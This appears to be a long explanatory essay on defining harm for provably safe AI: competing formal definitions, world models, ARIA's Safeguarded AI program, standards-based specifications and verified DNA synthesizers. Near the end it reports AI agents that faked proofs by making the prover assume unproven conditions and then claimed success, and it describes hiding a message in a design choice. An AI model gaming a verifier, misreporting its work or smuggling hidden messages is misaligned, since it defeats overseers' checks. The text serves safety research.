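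The word "caused" has a technical meaning here. In an example from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so simply comparing what happened with what would have happened without it shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues allow the comparison to hold some facts fixed. If it holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman, the model predicts that he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death.

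In *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), this definition gives different numbers for the two treatments. Treatment 2 harms all 20 patients it kills, including the 10 whom the disease would have killed later. Treatment 1 harms 16 in 100, because 80 percent of the 20 patients who die after it would have survived Treatment 2. Here the default level of well-being is a cure.

Each group objects to the other's default action, the baseline against which it measures harm. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that medicine normally measures harm against a placebo, so a drug that works less well than another is less beneficial, not harmful.

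The objection from Beckers and colleagues matters less when a system weighs harm against benefit, since treating nobody scores only 0.5. It matters more for a safety specification, which may only limit harm. An AI doctor that refused every patient would meet any such limit. Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, however, the same arithmetic implies that treating nobody would harm 46 patients in 100, so a limit of 10 would rule out refusing to treat as well as both treatments.

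### Failing to help

A usable definition of harm should distinguish harming people from not helping them. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it sounds odd to call this harm. Richens and colleagues avoid calling it harm by making "no gift" the default action, while Beckers and colleagues do so by making "no clubs" the default level of well-being.

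Both solutions depend on knowing what Robin was entitled to expect. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a diner who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters rely on tips, this harms the waiter, but in many European countries it does not. The causal model is the same in both places, so the difference comes entirely from the default.

In a more serious example, an AI system that reads brain scans misses an operable tumor, and the patient dies. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but a human would probably have caught this tumor. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default and don't try to settle it.

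Richens and colleagues describe a case that is harder to handle when harm is measured against a default level of well-being. Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, the default must be better than being robbed. But then Alice has also harmed Bob, because giving him the clubs would have prevented the robbery. An AI assistant that fails to mention a fraud aimed at its user would be in Alice's position. Calling its silence harmful seems right if its job includes screening messages, but not if its job is to translate recipes. Engineers can specify this distinction by giving each actor a default action, but they must first decide every actor's duties.

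### Harming one person to help others

A specification that forbids all harm would forbid most vaccines, since a few people react badly to them. One that only counts lives would permit killing one person to save several. Beckers and colleagues use the standard example of Billy, a healthy passerby whose organs could save five patients. Maximizing expected utility favors killing him. They argue that if the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody.

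That result again depends on the default, which was a cure in the treatment example. If the default for the five patients is also a cure, leaving Billy alone causes five deaths that an available action would have prevented. It therefore harms five people, while killing Billy harms one.

The penalty λ does not solve the problem either. Suppose harms and benefits are added up across people, and a vaccine saves 950 people but kills 10 who would otherwise have lived. The formula accepts the vaccine if 950 is more than (1 + λ) × 10, which means any λ below 94. It accepts killing one person to save five if λ is below 4. A λ of 50 gives the usual answers, accepting the vaccine and rejecting the killing, but it also permits killing one person to save 60. Any λ large enough to forbid killing one person to save 100 would also forbid the vaccine.

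Most people see a difference between the two cases that the totals don't reflect, because the vaccine spreads a small risk over everyone while the transplant singles out Billy. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a fixed penalty whenever a policy harms some identifiable group much more than the average person. The groups, which can be as small as one person, must be listed in advance. The penalty would protect Billy if leaving Billy alone harmed nobody. But if the default is a cure, leaving Billy alone harms the five patients, who are also a small group that suffers far more than average. Both choices then carry the penalty, so the comparison again depends on the totals.

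People also weigh equally small risks differently depending on their source. Beckers and colleagues note that people accept a one-in-a-million risk of death from driving more readily than the same risk from a poisonous gas. A specification could weight risks the same way, but its writers would have to decide whether to respect this difference as a preference or correct it as a mistake.

### Persuasion over many conversations

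The medical and transplant examples involve one action and one outcome, but an AI system that talks to people every day may change them gradually. Suppose each conversation with an AI companion makes a lonely user slightly less inclined to see friends, lowering their well-being by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule against any message that lowers well-being by more than 0.01 would never apply, yet after 500 conversations the user's well-being would have fallen by 0.5.

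The formal definition of Guaranteed Safe AI can handle this part of the problem because it evaluates a *policy*, the AI system's whole way of acting over time. Engineers can specify that the total loss must stay small, but they still have other questions to answer.

One question is what to compare the user's outcome with. Without the companion, the user might have been lonelier still, or might have joined a club. Beckers and colleagues show how much the choice of alternatives matters. In their example, an autonomous car steers into a fence to avoid a worse crash, injuring its driver, Bob. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car prevented something worse. If the car could also have alerted Bob, and Bob would have avoided both crashes, the verdict is harsher. A companion that can say anything could almost always have had a better conversation with the user.

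A definition of harm must also specify whose judgment of well-being counts. After 500 conversations, the user may sincerely prefer the companion to old friends. If we judge harm by the user's new preferences, successful persuasion will look harmless, but if we use the old ones, a teacher who changes a student's tastes may also count as harmful. Both definitions take the utility function as given. Beckers and colleagues allow it to belong to someone other than the person affected, such as a parent judging whether refusing ice cream harms a child, but adults would have good reason to object to others judging for them.

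The world model would also have to predict how conversations change people. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world model must cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. It also argues that engineers must build the model from conventional software or symbolic AI, not neural networks, so that they can prove things about it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behavior that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviors for each person and requiring the specification to hold for all of them.

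Proving safety for every case in a set works well when the set can be narrow. The fence proof covered any wind up to 10 meters per second, so it did not have to predict the wind. For persuasion, a set wide enough to be safe would probably include people who react disastrously to harmless remarks, and the verifier would then block nearly every conversation. A narrower set would exclude some real people.

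*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written later by one of the paper's co-authors, presents the approach as suited to AI systems that may no longer be safe to interact with directly because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter on the response asked how anyone would build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Keeping people from interacting directly with the AI avoids much of this problem, but it also rules out the chatbots and advisers that most people use.

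### How much the world model has to predict

In an online discussion of the 2024 paper, a critic argued that nearly all the difficulty is in knowing whether a predicted future contains harm. A model that predicts what a hospital's cameras will show could be extremely accurate and still contain no variable for "this patient is being poisoned", and the images might look normal until the patient died. Someone would have to extract that fact from the model's internal workings, which is an unsolved problem in AI safety. The critic added that once people have the right variables, they could often judge whether harm has occurred without a formal definition.

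Skalse agreed that both the definition and the world model are hard to create, but argued that detecting harm may be fairly easy once they exist. The world model can be less capable than the AI system it checks, because it only needs to predict the variables that the specification uses, for the outputs that the AI might produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modeling the Earth's climate, and they might similarly prove that an AI never copies itself to an outside computer. Researchers could also build the necessary variables into a model from the start, for example by having people and language models write it together, instead of searching for them in a black box.

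The critic replied that the variables in a specification can depend on almost anything in between. A model that cannot tell safe code from code with an undiscovered security flaw would have to reject all code, however cautiously its designers treated uncertainty.

Skalse's reply is right about specifications whose variables have few causes, or causes that engineers can bound. Auto GCAS needs a terrain map and the aircraft's position and performance, but not the reason the pilot stopped responding. A copy of an AI system has to leave through some connection, and engineers can list the connections. But food, money, medicine, other people and bad advice can all affect a person's health, so predicting it may require most of a complete model, even if health is the only variable in the specification.

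Skalse's most ambitious example falls between these cases. It is a detailed model of the human body that could check whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. The model would cover many of the causes that affect whether a drug harms people, but not a patient selling the pills.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish a world model's safety. Errors can also enter through the model's observations, its memory, the way it evaluates outcomes and the actions based on them. A model that predicts 99.9 percent of situations correctly may be wrong in exactly the ones an AI system seeks out.

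### Criticism and later research

Two of the most substantial critiques concern the world model more than the specification. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues had conceded part of this, writing that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells.

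In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals requiring a model of human biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. AI may shorten that considerably, but some of the knowledge will still have to come from experiments on living things. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that developers who limited themselves to formally verified tools would lose to competitors with generally capable AI.

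The 2024 paper's general reply to such doubts is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for accurate models to exist. This shows at most that some predictor exists, which could be the AI system itself. The verifier needs a model that people can inspect and trust, and the argument does not supply one.

Monitoring a system during operation is useful even when engineers have proved it safe. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program treated proofs as valid only under stated conditions, and engineers use monitors to learn when a condition has failed. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* liked the plan to monitor systems but went too far in thinking it pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. The same commenter called the idea that researchers could specify and verify non-trivial safety properties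 "risible".

Other work describes theoretical limits on what a verifier or monitor can do. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2021 result that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no general procedure can decide whether an action will cause harm. For example, suppose an action starts a program that will open a dangerous valve if it ever finishes. Deciding whether the action is harmful then means deciding whether the program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that it is computationally intractable for a system to check the meaning of its own outputs, even in simplified versions of the problem.

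These results rule out a verifier that always gives the right answer, but Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't need one. Its verifier can reject any action it cannot prove safe, as the dosing system rejected an uncertain dose. It will then also reject some harmless actions, and the F-16 engineers found that people switch off systems that interfere too often. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* notes that restricted systems and properties can still be easy to check.

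In a 2026 expansion of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, deciding whether an action harms someone under their definition probably takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect most practical cases to involve few variables or enough symmetry to simplify the work. Richens and colleagues think this limits the definition severely, since even their drug-dose model has continuous quantities, whose values a computer cannot list one by one. A world model for a general-purpose AI system would be far larger than either group's examples.

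Much technical research leaves the definition of harm to someone else. *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence via Differentiable Internal Alignment Embeddings* (2025), for example, describes a way to train AI systems to predict and avoid harm, but assumes that the designers supply a measurable harm signal. Leaving out the definition is reasonable only if someone else is working on it.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the main weakness is closure, which means treating a specification as finished once it is fixed. On this view, people can represent values formally, but they must be able to keep revising the specification. A harm specification would need something like aviation's practice of revising requirements after accidents, with one group authorized to make changes and another able to check them.

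An incomplete specification can still be safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system. For example, a rule that limits how hard a robot arm can push does not cover poisoning. That omission does not matter if the arm is bolted to a factory floor and handles steel, but it matters a great deal if the robot cooks. Limiting what an AI system can do therefore makes its harm specification easier to write. Several provable-AI projects have taken this approach, starting from existing rules.

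## Provable AI projects that borrow existing rules

Electricity networks have voltage limits, vaccines have storage temperatures, and internet protocols have published standards. People agreed on these rules before anyone proposed proving things about AI, and each can replace a general definition of harm within its own field. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began by looking for fields with such rules. Its first director, David Dalrymple, also led the proposal for Guaranteed Safe AI.

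### How ARIA's program changed

ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would use a formal world model and safety specifications to check what other AI agents do. According to the program's current thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), ARIA hoped to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and that this success would build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers.

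| When | What ARIA did |
| --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Offered £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects, with a second phase of about £8 million to follow |
| April 2025 | Had nine UK teams in the pilot phase |
| November 2025 | Stopped an £18 million competition to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper, and put the money into tools for modeling and proof |
| By May 2026 | Dropped the second phase of applications and chose cybersecurity as the main field |
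| Later in 2026 | Funded eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million |

The main reason was the speed of AI progress. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. ARIA would probably have selected none of the applicants for the £18 million, because ordinary AI models would soon have many of the abilities it wanted to pay for. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the applications also relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be openly available, which had turned out to be false. They were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general chat interface. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

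The program now has two parts. One develops open-source tools that many AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs, and the other applies those tools, starting with cybersecurity. The program is due to end in late 2027.

The change also made the specifications easier to find. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for pilot projects, had left out verified software because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. It noted that such software needs no separate world model, since the specification's logic already implies one. Physical applications do need one, so the call asked for fields that were predictable, had an existing method to compare against, and were "known in principle", meaning that the difficulty came from the number of interacting parts and not from unsolved science. These criteria exclude most of the hard cases of harm, but the candidate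 fields still included epidemiology, personalized teaching and robots working around people, where the results depend heavily on what people do.

Comparing an AI system with an existing method also helps define the baseline, on which the two groups defining harm disagreed. Ammann's example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. In a regulated field, doing nothing usually means continuing current practice, which engineers can measure. But current practice may be poor. If the voltage on a street already falls too low on ten evenings a year, an AI system that allows ten such evenings would be no worse than the baseline.

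### Voltage limits and charging cars

One pilot came from a power systems group at the University of Oxford. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes the aim as coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries with learning agents, which grid operators will not adopt without safety guarantees. The team planned test problems, a software platform, and an extension of that platform for ARIA's gatekeeper. Its listed outputs are a learning method that accounts for network limits and a demonstration that AI data centers could help stabilize the grid's frequency. They do not include a formal specification or a proof.

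A specification would be easy to start, because Britain's regulations already contain the numbers. Rules from 2002 set the supply to homes at 230 volts, plus 10 percent or minus 6 percent:

*at every home and every time t, 216.2 ≤ voltage ≤ 253*

Suppose, using invented figures, the last house on a street gets 236 volts before any car charges, and each charging car lowers this by 1.2 volts. The voltage can fall by 19.8 volts before it reaches the minimum of 216.2, so 16 cars can charge at once. On a cold evening, when heaters have already lowered the voltage to 228, only nine can.

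The voltage limit is a familiar engineering rule, but the 236 volts depends on how much power the neighbors are using. A proof could allow for the worst case, in which every home draws as much as its main fuse permits. That is many times the usual evening demand, so the proof would allow no cars to charge. A better design measures the voltage every few seconds and switches cars off when it gets too low. As with Auto GCAS, the proof can then be done without predicting why people act as they do. It needs only a limit on how far the voltage can fall between readings. If that limit is 6 volts, the controller has to keep the voltage above 222.2 volts, and 11 cars can charge on the mild evening.

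Human behavior matters more when the operator makes promises in advance. A company that sells the grid a reduction in demand for tomorrow evening has to predict how many drivers will plug in, and a low overnight price may lead them all to start charging at the same minute. The voltage rule also has the same weakness as the drone's fence, because a controller that never charges a car satisfies it. Someone has to add a requirement that cars get charged, and decide who waits when there isn't enough capacity.

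In two studies of similar problems, learned controllers fall well short of a guarantee. *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026) reports about 45 percent fewer voltage violations than the methods it compares against. Its controller keeps almost all points on the network above 95 percent of the nominal voltage, but the rule requires this of every point. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) adds a safety layer that changes the agents' planned actions as little as possible to keep the voltage within limits. The layer predicts the voltage with a model trained on measurements, without knowing how the network is wired. Any guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of a learned model, which was also the weak point in the proofs about TaxiNet.

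### Medicines and bridges

The start-up HASH did the most documented work on finding out what the rules are, in its pilot on medicine supply chains. For *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, its team held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. It then built a library of supply-chain processes, turned them into mathematical models with the University of Oxford and others, and created artificial data for testing.

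Some of the rules are ready to use. Many vaccines must stay between 2 and 8 degrees Celsius, medicines have fixed expiry dates, and many customers require a minimum remaining shelf life, such as six months. A program can check all of these from sensor readings and dates.

But the rules are a proxy for patients' health and can conflict with it. HASH notes that a temperature deviation can lead a company to discard a whole shipment even if the product is undamaged, and that regulations often prevent companies from moving identical medicines between countries. An AI system that followed every rule could destroy usable medicine during a shortage. Ink & Switch, a research lab, cites an estimate from the HASH report that cold-storage failures waste €4 billion of vaccines a year in Europe. In its 2024 call, ARIA wanted specifications for vaccine and drug supply to reflect public health, not profits.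 Writing such a specification would mean weighing a small risk from a warm vaccine against the risk of having no vaccine, which again requires defining harm.

Many of the rules people follow are also unwritten. HASH found that planners keep much of the logic of their decisions in their heads, including how they judge risks and when they think a rule can bend. In an interview with ARIA (2026), one of the project's leaders recalled that participants had used "model" and "specification" to mean completely different things, and that it could take a while to notice.

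Other pilots have published less. University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* lists a project with the drug company AstraZeneca that runs until November 2027. Mind Foundry's *Digital Custodians for Ageing Infrastructure* proposes AI agents that would forecast the condition of Britain's bridges and plan their maintenance with the engineering firm WSP. The measured results it reports, such as 48 percent lower costs, come from a commercial inspection tool and involve no proof. Engineers already have limits for the strength a bridge needs, but choosing which of thousands of bridges to repair first also depends on how people would travel if one closed.

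### Internet standards as specifications

In cybersecurity, ARIA could point to whole documents. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity projects, gives six examples of what teams might build. One is a server for TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Its specification starts from RFC 8446, the standard that defines the protocol, and in outline it is:

*for any sequence of network inputs, the server either processes the input as RFC 8446 prescribes or rejects it*

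Another example does the same for SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, with RFC 4252 and RFC 4253. These standards describe a sequence of states in which a client connects, agrees on keys with the server, and proves its identity before the server opens a session. The proof has to show that no input can make the server skip a step. In 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw of this type in libssh, a widely used SSH library, that let a client in without a password if it sent the message the server normally uses to announce a successful login.

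A borrowed standard is written in English, so it still has to be translated into a formal specification, and it can be wrong. The Terrapin attack, published in 2023, exploited a weakness in SSH's design in combination with later encryption methods, so code could follow the documents faithfully and still be vulnerable. ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may omit real attacks. It therefore planned eight-week cycles in which teams build and prove for six weeks, an independent red team attacks for one week, and the teams spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. It also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can check them for mistakes. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, and ARIA's announcement of the eight projects describes their aims, not results.

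The specification for SSH gives a session only to an "authorised principal", and a person has to decide who that is, just as an officer entered the permissions in HACMS. People also give away passwords, but ARIA's call covers only "pure cyber" attacks, which exclude tricking people, badly configured systems and compromised suppliers. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 percent of the global cost of cyberattacks, so even a perfect proof of this kind would not prevent most of that cost.

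One of ARIA's examples deals directly with AI, requiring every message, tool call or physical command from a model to pass through a chain of checks before it takes effect. The proof would show that nothing can bypass the checks, but not that the checks are right, and ARIA places the filters that judge content outside the proof. The proof would still be useful, because a filter that an attacker can bypass protects nobody. But whoever builds a filter to stop harmful advice still has to decide what harmful advice is.

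ARIA treats part of this as a question for society. Its *Safeguarded AI* lists six teams working on topics including AI that follows the law, public deliberation about specifications, and ways to combine people's differing views of acceptable risk. Ammann wants specifications to be close to what the people affected would endorse on reflection. Law and deliberation can settle who chooses the numerical limit in a specification, but they cannot provide a model that predicts whether the system will stay below it.

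### A DNA synthesizer that demands a proof

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, proposed in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) to put such checks into hardware. A device would act only after receiving a proof that the action complies with a formal rule, which they call a provable contract. One of their examples is a DNA synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA to order. In outline, it would work like this:

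1. A customer submits a sequence and a proof that it complies with the rule.
2. A small checker in the machine examines the proof.
3. The machine makes the DNA only if the checker accepts.

Because the checker rejects false proofs, it doesn't matter who wrote them. The paper is a proposal, and it reports no working device.

Everything depends on the rule. The simplest version uses a list of forbidden sequences:

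*no stretch of 50 bases in the order also appears in a listed sequence*

This is an ordinary engineering limit. An order of 1,000 bases contains 951 such stretches, and a computer can check them all against a list almost instantly. The machine could do this itself, so a proof from the customer adds little. The proof needs to show instead that the machine always makes the comparison and that nobody can bypass it, as with ARIA's chain of checks. A customer's proof would be more valuable for a stronger rule, such as "nothing made from this sequence can cause disease", but biology has no model from which anyone could prove that.

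Somebody has to write the list of forbidden DNA sequences, and governments have a starting point. The United States keeps a list of dangerous organisms and toxins, which the law requires it to review at least every two years. That list mostly names organisms, and many of their genes also occur in harmless relatives. Forbidding every gene would block a lot of ordinary research, and choosing among them takes expert judgment about which ones make the organism dangerous. In 2023, US guidance for companies that sell DNA extended screening from listed organisms to any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

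Screening for known threats can miss new ones, as could the catalogs of attacks that HACMS used. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that screening software had missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did the study on computers, so they could not determine how many of the proteins would have been harmful. Still, their results show that a list of threats can become incomplete even when no new organism appears, and that its maintainers can close much of the gap if someone checks for it.

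Tegmark and Omohundro also propose contracts that govern changes to other contracts. Such a contract could ensure that only an authorized committee adds or removes a sequence, but not that the committee chooses well. Outside review is harder here than for ARIA's projects, because a public list of the most dangerous sequences would help the people it is meant to stop. SecureDNA, an existing screening service, uses cryptography to compare orders with its database without revealing either. That protects the list but prevents most scientists from checking it for gaps.

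Judging a customer's purpose would require a model of human behavior. Vaccine researchers have good reasons to order sequences that a terrorist might want, so banning every listed sequence would stop useful work. Screening companies therefore check who the customer is. A synthesizer could similarly require a signed permit, which would verify identity instead of intentions. As with the authorized operators in HACMS, a researcher with a valid permit may still have bad intentions.

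Unlike the HACMS helicopter, a DNA synthesizer may be in the attacker's own laboratory. The proof therefore has to assume that the hardware resists tampering by an owner with as much time as they like. The rule would also protect people only if it applied to nearly every machine, including those bought before the checker existed.

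## What the cases share and whether the experience transfers

ARIA's projects and the proposed DNA synthesizer borrow existing written rules. Most of the defense and aviation projects did the same, at least in part. The table compares nine specifications, one of them for cars, with the harm specification that Guaranteed Safe AI would need.

| Case | Source of the specification | Authority behind it | Vocabulary | Main assumption | Validation |
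| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HACMS aircraft | Attack catalogs, a NATO message standard, the team's own reasoning | DARPA for the aim, NATO for the message levels | Messages, keys, senders | Authorized users may order anything | Red-team attacks |
| seL4 isolation | Rules for classified documents, later research | None for the theorem; system designers choose the permitted flows | Memory, permissions, partitions | The processor behaves as modeled | Small test cases, failed proof attempts, a red team |
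| Flight guidance system | Hazard analysis, English requirements | US and European aviation rules | Modes, switches, display cues | Crews notice and correct a wrong mode | Simulation, review of counterexamples |
| MCAS | Boeing's design | FAA guidance on pilots' reactions | Measured angle of attack, flaps, autopilot | Pilots respond within seconds | Simulator trials without the real alarms |
| Auto GCAS | Flight physics, a terrain map, pilots' comfort | US Air Force | Predicted path, terrain height, seconds | Map, position and performance data are accurate enough | Flight tests, then service |
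| "Well clear" for drones | A right-of-way rule, collision-avoidance thresholds | RTCA and the FAA | Distance, altitude, time | Other aircraft fly as radar records suggest | Simulated traffic, proofs about the definition |
| ACAS Xu networks | Researchers' idea of sensible advice | None | Distances, angles, speeds | Sensor readings are accurate | Expert judgment |
| Following distance for cars | A treaty duty, braking arithmetic | Mobileye proposed it; regulators would set the numbers | Speeds, gaps, braking rates | The car in front brakes no harder than a set limit | Traffic recordings can check the limit |
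| TaxiNet | Taxiway size, Boeing's requirement | Boeing | Offset and heading | The network's error stays within a limit | Simulation, monitors during taxiing |
| Harm to people | Competing definitions | None for harm in general | Whatever the world model contains | The model covers every important cause | No accepted method |

### What made the engineering cases manageable

Most of the teams started from an existing rule or a physical limit, such as a mountain or the edge of a taxiway. They also needed few variables. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers, and the taxiing proofs track two.

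People also agreed on which event to prevent. Nobody disputes that an aircraft should not hit a ridge, so the arguments were about margins, such as whether 450 or 700 feet of altitude is enough. And engineers could use tests to find and correct mistakes before anyone was killed. RTCA changed an "and" to an "or" after 1.3 million simulated encounters, and the HACMS red team reported each flaw in time for the next version. MCAS is the exception, because Boeing's trials left out the alarms that a real sensor failure sets off.

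The cases differ most in how much their specifications refer to things outside the computer. seL4's isolation theorem refers almost entirely to things inside it, so researchers could find most of the theorem's mistakes by reasoning. The specifications for MCAS and the A320's landing logic depended on assumptions about pilots and wet runways, and people learned of their mistakes from accidents.

The specifications also differed in whether an outside authority wrote them. No outside body wrote the ten ACAS Xu properties or the list of permitted flows on the HACMS quadcopter, and the proofs were useful anyway. An authority becomes important when people outside the project have to accept the result, as with "well clear", which had to satisfy airline pilots, air traffic controllers and drone operators.

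### The question HACMS left out

HACMS faced a small version of the problem of defining harm and avoided it by assuming that an authorized user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft. That assumption was reasonable for a military drone because armed forces have other ways to control their operators, including training and courts-martial.

If an AI system were the operator, the same assumption would exclude the main danger. The AI would have valid keys and send well-formed commands, so every HACMS theorem about messages would still be true even if the AI flew the aircraft into a crowd.

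The geofence the team added in Phase 3 is a partial answer. It limits where the helicopter can go no matter who gives the orders, and its designers could specify a boundary without having to define a bad order. Several of the best replies to skeptics of Guaranteed Safe AI take this form.

### No authority has written rules for harm in general

Regulators have rules for drug doses and supply voltages, but none that cover everything an AI system might do to people. Holloway and Graydon found that aviation's software guidelines rely on a separate safety process and on the system requirements that process helps to shape. An AI developer who copied aviation's proofs without that process would have no safety requirements to prove the system meets.

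*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that engineers can list the states a system must not enter in one particular setting, and specify the system's job separately, without needing a complete definition. A warehouse robot, for example, has to reach the right shelf and must never enter the aisle where people walk. A developer could repeat this in many fields, so that the narrow specifications together give wide coverage.

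The reply names electricity grids and supply chains as good candidates but concedes that chatbots are a poor one, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety in it. The objection therefore holds for general advisers and companions, and is much weaker for systems that do one job in a regulated field.

### The environment is open

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. One analysis attributes about 20 percent of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

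A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* showed that the difficulty arises even without physics. A program that sends only ordinary requests could, through one particular sequence of them, trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. It is feasible to prove that the program resists attack, since that is a property of the program itself, but proving that it harms nothing else would require a description of every system it might reach.

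Defenders answer that a model can be correct without being exact. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" may be true of a machine whose exact temperature nobody can predict. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* applies this idea to viruses. Dickson assumes that proving a virus harmless would require simulating a whole human body for years. The reply instead proposes checking each protein the virus makes against each protein on the surface of human cells, and declaring the virus harmless only if no pair could let it into a cell. If there were, hypothetically, 30 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, this would mean checking 90,000 pairs, which is a lot of work but finite.

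Because of this caution, the check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. It covers only one kind of harm. Dickson points out that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which doesn't depend on surface proteins.

Omohundro, who took part in the discussion of Dickson's essay, wants to make the other systems robust. If engineers prove that no request can break the database server, nobody has to prove that every program on the internet is harmless to it. Each proof then concerns one system with a known boundary. This is probably the best answer for software, though it requires the owners of vulnerable systems to replace them. It does not work for people, because nobody can redesign them to resist persuasion.

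Monitors can also detect when an assumption has failed, as they did when Collins Aerospace tested its badly trained taxiing networks. One design checks only that, after the AI's next step or two, a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. This is much easier than proving that everything the AI will ever do is safe, but it requires a backup that works. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, and a grid controller can switch off a car charger. A chatbot that stops responding does no further damage, but the user still believes what it already said.

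### People disagree about harm

Young argues from information theory that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as harm must be incomplete. "Well clear" was also ambiguous, but a panel still defined it numerically. The parties to that negotiation agreed that collisions were bad, whereas people disagree about whether harm has occurred at all. The same treatment harms 10 patients in 100 under one formal definition and 20 under the other.

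Engineers can sometimes avoid the dispute by proving a narrow condition that is sufficient to rule out a particular harm. If a robot arm cannot reach outside its cage, it cannot strike anyone outside, however injury is defined. People who define harm differently can also agree that an AI system should not copy itself to outside computers. Young's own proposal takes a similar approach, using physically enforced limits that don't depend on software.

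A written specification also gives opponents something definite to dispute. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* contrasts this with training a model on written principles, where it is hard to tell how the principles affect the model's behavior. A specification helps with accountability, but people who can read a rule may still reject it. For persuasion, or for weighing one person's injury against another's benefit, there may be no narrow condition that most people accept.

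### A capable system may find what the specification omits

An AI system that optimizes for passing a check may search for gaps in the proof, unlike the wind in the drone fence case. There is already a mild example. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software and proved properties of it. When one agent could not prove some conditions, it inserted a command that made the prover assume them, and reported success. Philipp added a rule against this, but agents later got around the prover by excluding many parts of the code from the proof.

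Human review caught the trick with the assumptions, and attackers can look for such gaps on purpose. The HACMS red team did this for a human-written specification, and ARIA plans a week of attacks in each eight-week cycle. AI systems can help by proposing surprising cases that a draft specification allows.

Developers can also reduce the AI's freedom to choose among answers. Suppose an isolated AI designs a machine part, and 1,024 designs meet the specification equally well. By choosing among them, the AI could pass a hidden 10-bit message to someone outside, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

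This closes the hidden channel but may make an omission in the specification worse. One way to get a unique answer is to ask for the cheapest design and break ties by a fixed rule. If the specification omits fire resistance, the cheapest design is likely to be flammable.

Isolation has a similar limit. It blocks only the channels that engineers thought of, and seL4's theorem did not cover timing leaks. The reply to critics also limits its claim to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, and does not offer Guaranteed Safe AI as a solution for systems that can.

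### Some errors may not be survivable

Aviation improved its requirements by investigating accidents, but the second 737 MAX crash still happened after the first had exposed the problem. If an AI system's first serious error could be a catastrophe, there may be no chance to revise the specification afterward.

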